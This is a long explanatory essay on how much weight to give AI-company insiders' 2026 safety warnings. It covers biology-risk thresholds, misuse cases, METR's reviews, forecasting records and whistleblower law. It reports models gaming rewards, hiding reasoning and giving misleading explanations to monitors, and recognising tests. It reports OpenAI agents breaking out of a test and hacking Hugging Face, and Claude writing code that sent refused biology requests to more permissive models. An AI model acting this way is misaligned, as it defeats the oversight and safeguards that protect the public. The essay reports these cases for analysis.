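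In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new weapon and improve the team's chances. So it restricted biology research in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model, and planned to give only vetted users the full biological abilities. Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-funded state could still have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted model, for example by stealing it. Saunders had raised the same problem at OpenAI two years earlier.

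These restrictions affect many harmless users. When Fable 5 blocked a biology question, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that made this happen about 85% less often in the company's tests. The update was mainly meant to help people with everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing, though, it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

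TIME pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's policy was voluntary and that the company judged its own compliance. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in September 2026 that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2 rest on small tests. For Mythos 5, the company asked five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, to plan a catastrophic biological attack on paper. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but none produced a plan without critical gaps. A trial on chemical weapons had a comparison group, but it compared seven chemists who used the model with only three who did not.

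The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. If a model can make up for missing expertise in defending a crop, it might do the same for someone planning an attack.

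Five new pairs did the exercise with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. This time the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. With so few pairs, one talented biologist could change the result.

Anthropic also asked experts to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of the company's models 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

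In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders never gave any team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what number would have triggered the threshold. The question is fair because a company that has not set the number in advance can always decide that its latest model falls just short.

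### Anthropic's September misuse report

In the week Coxon resigned, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In all five, the users had evaded the company's ban on access from certain regions.

| Research | What Claude's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, for work at a military institute | Blocked the original grant application, but Claude later helped edit related research documents |
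| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, leaving the researcher with the weakest ones and mainly clerical help |
| Studying the virus family that includes smallpox | Did not block it; Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application in about an hour |
| Developing drugs from animal venoms | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through |

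Some press accounts made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Common Dreams relays an NBC News report that Anthropic blocked all attempts in the case involving the mosquito-borne virus, but this describes only the beginning of the case. The researchers had been using a platform that gave scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this change.

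The venom and toxin research got through because Anthropic had designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds. The company concluded that it could not reliably judge an expert's intent with a filter, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

Anthropic did not accuse the scientists of making weapons. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote, and NBC reported that the company had found no concrete instance of nefarious intent. The research could also lead to vaccines or painkillers. Anthropic was suspicious largely because of the circumstances, such as the military institute and one researcher's request that Claude keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

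Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, was less cautious. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence does not support such a strong claim.

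The cases also differ from the danger Amodei described to senators in 2023 because they involved working scientists rather than unskilled attackers. Anthropic said the cases were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though it could count only the activity it detected.

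### Whether laboratory work still stands in the way

Sceptics can object that knowing how to make a weapon is not enough, because an attacker also needs practical skill, suitable equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell. The trial by Hong and colleagues strongly supports this objection, since about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Anthropic's five teams likewise found Mythos 5 weakest at the stages of acquiring and producing a weapon.

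Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Eight weeks is also a short time for a beginner. The AI group generally got further before failing, and some of its members might have finished with more time.

A trained scientist with a laboratory has already overcome most of these obstacles, and Anthropic's tests suggest that Mythos 5 would help such scientists most. Coxon's ranking of the dangers therefore seems more plausible if he was thinking of expert teams rather than lone novices.

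Even a small uplift could matter if many people tried. Suppose 100 people a year attempted an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeded would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the figure would rise to:

1 − 0.9986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13.1%

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people would try. If almost nobody did, the same uplift would add very little risk.

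Hong and colleagues tested models without filters, so a real attacker facing safeguards should get less help than those models gave. But 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards of the time. Anthropic's filters have become much stricter since then, though the platform described in its misuse report got around them by switching to other companies' models.

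### Proof that could help an attacker

Unlike most other insiders, an employee who wants to prove that a model is dangerous in biology cannot safely publish the evidence. If a tester gets a model to produce a workable plan for a weapon, publishing the transcript would prove the danger but also give everyone the plan. The tester's questions alone might show people how to get around the safeguards. If the tester says only that the results were frightening, readers have to take that on trust.

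Computer security researchers partly solve a similar problem by reporting software flaws privately, waiting for the company to fix them and then publishing the details. This works less well in biology because a company can correct its model but cannot make people immune to a germ, so the details may stay dangerous for many years.

Anthropic shared its findings with the authorities but withheld the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques in its five cases, partly to protect the scientists, whom publicity might have put at risk. This was probably the responsible choice, but the public cannot check whether Anthropic or Weber described the researchers more accurately.

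Many facts are safe to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from a test score, the number of testers or the news that a company released a model before finishing its biological tests. Saunders kept to such facts in his testimony, criticising OpenAI's testing and security without describing any weapon.

An insider who has the actual transcript needs to show it to an authority that employs biologists and can keep it confidential. Saunders asked the senators for "a clear point of contact" and legal protection for employees who came forward.

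A company could also use secrecy to hide a merely embarrassing test result by calling it too dangerous to publish, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. An insider could similarly claim to have proof that was too dangerous to show. An official who had seen the evidence could tell the public whether the company or the insider was right without repeating the dangerous details.

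## How much weight do insider warnings deserve?

Insiders can rarely publish their evidence, so most listeners have to judge a warning by the person who gives it. They have to decide separately whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker knows something outsiders do not, and whether the forecast is right. A ship's engineer who refuses to sail because he thinks the boiler will explode is probably sincere, and he has seen the boiler, but he may still be wrong.

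### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some sceptics say that talk of extinction is advertising, because investors will want a share of any product powerful enough to end the world. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) dismissed the September warnings as "manufactured concerns". Coxon had expected this and wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" in his thread.

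A denial costs nothing, so it is weak evidence. Giving up money is better evidence, because someone who only wanted to promote a company would normally keep its shares. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much better. The numbers here are invented. Imagine 200 employees who warn the public as they leave, of whom 100 are sincere and 100 are not. Half of the sincere ones give up equity to do it, but only a tenth of the others do. That makes 50 sincere people and 10 insincere ones, so the chance that someone who gave up equity is sincere is:

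50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%

The listener started at even odds and ended at 83% because sincere people were five times as likely as insincere people to make the sacrifice. If they were only twice as likely, the listener would end at 67%. People also give up equity because they are exhausted or have a better offer, and the more often that happens, the weaker a sacrifice is as evidence of sincerity.

Kokotajlo's case fits the example well, because he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. Coxon's case is less clear, because he gave up only unvested Anthropic stock and kept his OpenAI shares, and he has not disclosed what those shares are worth.

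Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, pressed Coxon on this at a public event on November 9. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said he was keeping them because "I like money, bro." He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after several days of ridicule, he committed to giving the full value to AI safety organisations. A promise made under that pressure is weaker evidence of sincerity than one made in September would have been. On the other hand, Coxon told Reich that he was not sure he had been right to leave Anthropic and might go back to an AI company, which someone running a publicity campaign would be unlikely to volunteer.

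The charge is more plausible against companies than against people who have left them. Amodei answered a version of it in November, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin questioned whether Anthropic's conduct matched its warnings. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company business. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Its biology filters block so much harmless work that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

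Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and the removal of Anthropic's promise to stop on its own if it could not show the risk was acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company's decision in several cases. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. A company can believe its product is dangerous and still want to sell more of it than anyone else, which is roughly what Coxon accused Anthropic of.

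Share prices do not show how much weight the warnings deserve either. Two months after the September warnings, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever, so the warnings evidently did not deter investors. Its shares first fell below their offer price on November 24, the day Axios published employees' fears about unreleased models, but the whole market had been falling that month.

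### Why a sincere warning can still be wrong

Almost everyone who has looked closely at Coxon, Kokotajlo or Hubinger concludes that they are sincere, but their sincerity is little evidence of whether AI will kill people.

Suppose a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%. Sincere insiders would give a public warning in 60% of the cases where the danger is real. They would also do so in 50% of the cases where it is not, because the technology looks alarming from close up and many of them were already worried when they took the job. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at:

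(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 11.8%

These figures are also invented, but the change is small whenever sincere people would say much the same thing in a dangerous world as in a safe one. The OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away was wrong, but presumably sincere.

Many insiders have now given the same warning. If ten of them had reached their views independently, the same arithmetic would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 41%. But they have worked in the same few buildings and read the same forums, and some have managed one another, so they may be repeating one argument rather than reporting ten observations. Their agreement would count for more if they had reached it from different evidence, such as biology trials, security logs and training results.

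### Who leaves, who stays and who speaks

The public hears from a small and unusual part of the workforce. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think its work could end in catastrophe. If one in 20 of them speaks out, and one in 200 of the other employees publicly says that everything is fine, the public will hear from 10 worried insiders and 4 unworried ones. About 71% of the insiders who spoke would be worried, compared with 20% of the staff.

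Something like this probably happens. The most worried employees have the strongest reason to resign, and reporters have little reason to interview an engineer who is fairly relaxed. Safety teams also attract people who were already worried. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution, and Hubinger and Marks both study how alignment fails.

Selection also works in the opposite direction. A person who thinks building superintelligence is monstrous will probably not apply for a job building it, so the companies hire from people who are comfortable enough with the idea to take part. Employees then have colleagues they like, an interesting job and, at Anthropic, equity worth millions of dollars on average. Someone who is privately frightened can lose most of that by saying so, which makes the silence of thousands of employees poor evidence that they are calm.

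Not all insiders who resign fear extinction. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, and resigned the same week the company dismissed three of its safety researchers. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes Robinson's worries as mundane. Robinson thought the companies were not nearly careful enough, and that new rules would achieve little without a change of culture. He admitted that resigning with a warning had become "something of a cliché". His testimony is useful because he judged OpenAI's safety work harshly without starting from the belief that AI would kill everyone.

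Nobody can tell which kind of selection is stronger without asking the people who have not spoken. The July letter on pacing came closest to doing this, but its 1,324 signatories, from nearly a dozen companies, are only about a quarter as many people as Anthropic alone employs, and they did not endorse any estimate of extinction risk. An anonymous survey of a whole company, run by outsiders who published the questions and the response rate, would be much better evidence than another open letter.

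### General warnings and checkable claims

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter to his colleagues. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, biological weapons and several other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people, including himself and Anthropic's staff, to let their values govern their actions. He did not name a specific decision, model or test.

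The letter attracted a lot of attention for something so general. Sharma had held a senior safety job, and his unease about it is worth knowing. But no investigator could confirm or refute what he wrote, and readers could take it as a verdict on Anthropic, the AI industry or modern life. Some of the claims other insiders have made since then are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Insider | Claim | What outsiders can establish |
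|---|---|---|
| Sharma, February 2026 | The world is in peril from several crises at once | Nothing specific enough to check |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Models now routinely recognise tests | Anthropic lists this among the main uncertainties in its own risk assessment, but outsiders do not know how often it happens |
| Coxon, October 2026 | Staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully | Only the companies' review records could settle it |
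| Kokotajlo, October 2026 | OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face | OpenAI's published dates agree with him |

The entry on recognising tests draws on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely, then lists ways this argument could fail. One is that models may notice evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This formal admission raises the same concern as an insider's remark, but only as a possibility.

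Checkable claims can also change a listener's estimate much more than general ones. If the listener again starts at 10%, and investigators confirm a fact that would turn up in 40% of dangerous cases but only 10% of safe ones, the probability of danger rises to about 31%, compared with 11.8% for the sincere but general warning. However, a specific claim can turn out to be false, and an employee who makes one is more likely to break a contract.

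### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best way to learn whether insiders know something important is to show outsiders the same material and see whether it changes their minds. METR has now done this as an outsider at Anthropic more than once.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July, mainly because those models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the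 public evidence suggested.

This supports part of what the insiders say and undercuts another part. METR did not find that July's models were about to kill anybody. But if the main protection is that a model is too weak to do much harm, that protection will disappear as models improve, which is the insiders' central worry. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

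METR published a deeper investigation on November 5. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. They were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup, and thought that AI itself accounted for most of it. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, so it deserves less trust than the benchmark scores.

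In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed since the jump that came with Mythos, because the acceleration was clear only from the unreleased ones. On this point, insiders knew something that well-informed outsiders did not, and the outsiders moved towards the insiders' view when they saw the evidence.

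The public still can't check most of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His second reason is a fair one for anyone who fears acceleration, but readers still have to take the evidence on trust, now from METR instead of Anthropic's employees.

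The Blaze thinks they should not. It points out that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former colleague and housemate of Amodei, and that several METR staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. The connections are real, and METR's researchers may share some assumptions with the people they assess. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in both directions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. After an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report. If METR simply wanted to help Anthropic, or to frighten people, its assessments would have been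 more consistent.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main problems they described. First, training with rewards can teach an advanced model to game the rewards and get around its restrictions. Second, models increasingly hide their reasoning, and some of the strongest have produced misleading explanations that seemed designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

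Some of the sources said these systems had been difficult, and at times impossible, to control in tests. One researcher predicted that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some in the group thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

In some ways, this report is better evidence than a single resignation. Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one unhappy employee, and many of them described things they had observed at work. Outsiders can also confirm the claim that the companies have models well beyond the public ones, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

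The alarming part is harder to check because Axios did not publish test results, and readers do not know how many employees it approached or how many of them disagreed. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman, argued that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and public testimony with documents would be more informative than anonymous quotations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the account in the replies IBTimes UK quotes in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

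### Huang and Trump

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the warnings do harm. In a podcast early in 2026, he complained that "very well-respected people" had promoted a "doomer narrative, end-of-the-world narrative, science fiction narrative". He believes they want regulations that would hold the industry back and are scaring people away from investments that would make AI better, according to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*. In September he also opposed the call for a slowdown.

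If Huang is right that the warnings drive investors away, then critics who call them a sales pitch are wrong about their effect. Huang has a financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, but that does not make him wrong, just as Coxon's OpenAI shares do not make Coxon wrong. A stronger objection is that his argument assumes money spent on AI makes it safer. Insiders such as Hubinger and Pachocki say that capabilities are improving faster than alignment, in which case more investment could widen the gap. Huang also spoke several months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the idea of an AI breaking out of a test and hacking another company still seemed far-fetched.

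President Trump called the September warnings hoaxes, which implies that the people who gave them were lying, but the evidence is against this. People do not usually give up most of their savings for a story they have made up, and OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack. Trump's other argument, that whoever wins AI wins, is more serious because it does not depend on anyone lying. Someone could believe every word of Coxon's thread and still think that a Chinese lead would be worse. But Turner warned in New York that misaligned AI could become another adversary, and a government that raced ahead and lost control of its own systems would not have won.

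### AI as "normal technology"

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the insiders in more detail, and they accept much more of what the insiders say. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They objected to treating AI like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

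Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations can change will determine how fast society is transformed. They give the example of drugs, which AI may design in days but which need years of clinical trials, a delay that superintelligence would not eliminate. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a clever enough machine will remove such obstacles. They want a range of defences against AI's risks, in which alignment is only one part and society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents becomes central.

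They also doubt that self-improvement is as close as the insiders believe. Most tests of AI research skills use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has advanced very quickly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tests and open-ended ones. In their project, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

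This is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It conflicts less with METR's findings than it might seem to, because METR also concluded that AI alone could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models. METR measured how much AI speeds up human researchers, who still supply the judgement that the agents in these experiments lacked. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress, and it expected fully autonomous contributions to become more important soon.

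The insiders have a stronger reply about harm. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI because organisations such as hospitals have to choose to adopt it, but AI can cause harm without being adopted. Nobody at Hugging Face chose to adopt OpenAI's agents. Slow adoption would not stop a system from copying itself onto poorly protected computers, just as clinical trials would not slow down a germ. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that this is why they want stronger defences, and Hugging Face did lock the agents out. So the disagreement is largely about whether defences could hold against a system far more capable than the July agents, and no experiment has tested that.

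In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She may be right about its readers, but this objection has the same weakness as the charge of marketing, because people's reasons for liking an argument do not show whether it is correct.

### Surveys and forecasting records

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject putting a number on the risk of extinction. In a 2024 essay that they list in *At a glance*, they call such probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". The estimates are personal judgements that look more precise than they are. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no one has a record of earlier superintelligences, and no accepted theory predicts what one would do.

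Surveys of researchers give some support to this criticism. In late 2023, AI Impacts, the group behind the 2022 survey, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. No individual contradicted themselves, since each group answered a different version, but the wording evidently influenced the answers.

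The survey shows that concern extends well beyond the staff of a few companies, but only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. A third version of the question asked about the next hundred years, and the median answer was again 5%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within ten years is far more pessimistic, even though the survey used a wider definition that includes disempowerment as well as death.

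Professional forecasters expect slower progress than the insiders do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that this happens within the century. Coxon expects potentially very dangerous systems by the end of 2027. A system could be dangerous long before it surpassed professionals in all these occupations, but that explains only part of the twenty-year gap.

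The forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The 2026 panel answered before the Hugging Face attack and METR's November findings, so some of its members might now give earlier dates.

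Kokotajlo is one of the few insiders with a forecasting record long enough to evaluate. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026 that anticipated the spread of AI assistants very well. He expected some developments too late, such as AI matching expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he predicted for 2025. In 2022, Meta built a system that ranked among the top tenth of human players.

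His group's later scenario, *AI 2027*, has a more mixed record. The group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast speed. By November 2026, thezvi judged that the acceleration METR had measured was several months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons use different measures, and the first is a self-assessment, but they suggest that *AI 2027* was roughly right about the direction of progress and less reliable about its timing.

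A good record of this kind is a reason to take Kokotajlo seriously when he predicts what AI will be able to do next year, but it is much weaker support for his 70% estimate of catastrophe. He has had many chances to test his predictions about capabilities and learn from the results. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting what a superintelligence would do to the people who built it.

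## What do ordinary secrecy and whistleblower laws allow an AI employee to say?

Outsiders can learn far more from specific facts from inside an AI company than from a general warning, but those facts are the riskiest thing for an employee to publish. American companies can usually fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, by default, no federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has protected them in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and on particular subjects, such as fraud against shareholders. State laws and court decisions fill some of the gaps.

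In an example from the institute, a company's safety tests show that a new model, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around its safeguards), can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco worked on those tests and wants to warn somebody. What she can safely say depends mostly on whom she tells and whether the company has broken a law.

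### Promises of secrecy

The engineer has probably signed a non-disclosure agreement that covers almost everything she learns at work. American courts generally let adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Judges have sometimes refused on that ground to enforce secrecy agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but she cannot know in advance whether a particular judge will. If she put her chance of losing at only 10% and the possible damages at $5 million, her expected loss would still be $500,000 before legal fees.

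Trade-secret law would apply to an AI company's employee even if she had not signed a contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to protect. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are an obvious example because a competitor could use them to run the model. The fact that a model failed a safety test is harder to classify because competitors might not gain much from knowing it. Her contract would still make it confidential, since the contract probably covers much more than trade secrets.

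Revealing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit and sometimes to prosecution. The federal offence, in U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. An engineer who published a test result purely as a warning would have a good defence to that charge. But a company that sued her for damages would not have to prove that she wanted anyone to profit.

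These laws also protect companies' secrets from rivals, a purpose that a worried employee might support. The institute points out that if whistleblower law excused every disclosure about advanced models, a company could get a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's engineers.

The engineer may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, but the California law in Counsel Stack's *California § 12964.5* bars employers from using one to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. This applies whether the employer requires the signature as a condition of the job, in exchange for a bonus or on departure. In 2022 the Silence No More Act extended the rule from sexual harassment alone to unlawful acts in general, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and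 the seven-day deadline OpenAI gave some of its departing employees would normally include exactly five.

California's rule does not protect criticism of lawful conduct. If releasing the model in the example broke no law, a non-disparagement clause could still bar the engineer from criticising the release. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped these clauses from their standard agreements, but the California law would not stop another company from using them to prevent such criticism.

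### Giving secrets to the government

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can give a trade secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, without liability if they do so in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include it in a court filing under seal, which keeps the document from the public. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. According to the law firm Troutman, the act's drafters added this immunity late in the process so that employers could not bully whistleblowers by threatening to sue them for theft.

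Employers must mention the immunity in their secrecy agreements, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that does neither can still sue an employee, but it cannot make her pay its legal fees or the extra damages that courts award for wilful theft.

The immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, so the company might still sue the engineer for breach of contract, though a court could refuse to enforce the contract. The Act does not prohibit the company from firing her or excuse her if she broke into files she had no right to open. The immunity also does not cover a report about a danger that she does not suspect is illegal.

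A court first granted the immunity in 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the company responded with a claim that she had wrongly given trade secrets to her lawyer. The court held that the Act protected her. It also makes sense for the engineer to tell a lawyer first, because she may suspect that the release is illegal without knowing which law it breaks.

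### Protection from dismissal in California

The institute considers section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code the most important existing protection for people at frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in the state. The law (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024) forbids employers to retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the violation happened. The law also forbids punishing her because the employer thinks she might make a report, or because she refuses to take part in something illegal.

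The same section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Suppose the engineer gives a state agency a trade secret, in confidence, as evidence of a crime. The federal Act prevents the company from winning a trade-secret lawsuit against her, but it does not protect her job. Read literally, California's exception means that state law may not protect it either. She would probably be safer describing the violation first and leaving out technical secrets that investigators do not need.

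A California employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. That is small by the industry's standards, since Anthropic's staff hold equity worth millions of dollars on average. The penalty is added to other remedies, and a court can also order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees. For a well-paid researcher, being able to recover the value of unvested shares would matter much more than the penalty.

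### Dangerous but legal

If the company broke no law by releasing the model, section 1102.5 would not protect the engineer. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, show how hard it can be to tell whether a company has broken the law. In their example, a company finds that its model can be made to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. It adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that fits, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But an employee deciding whether to report the company before the disaster could not count on that.

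New technology often creates this sort of uncertainty. Bullock and Arnold recall that when the music-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time courts ruled, other services were using slightly different technology. The Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005, and an AI company could release many models during a six-year delay like that.

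California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and a pending federal bill would protect more. Among older laws, New York's is unusual because it protects reports of danger as well as illegality. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, 2022) covers any activity that an employee reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until 2022 an employee generally had to show both a violation and a danger, but either is now enough.

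This difference reflects two ideas of what whistleblowing is for. If its main purpose is to help the authorities enforce the law, it makes sense to protect only reports of lawbreaking. New York also treats employees as a source of information about hazards that legislators have not yet addressed. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends New York's approach as the model for AI laws. Illinois has a similar danger test, which protects any employee in the state who acts in good faith.

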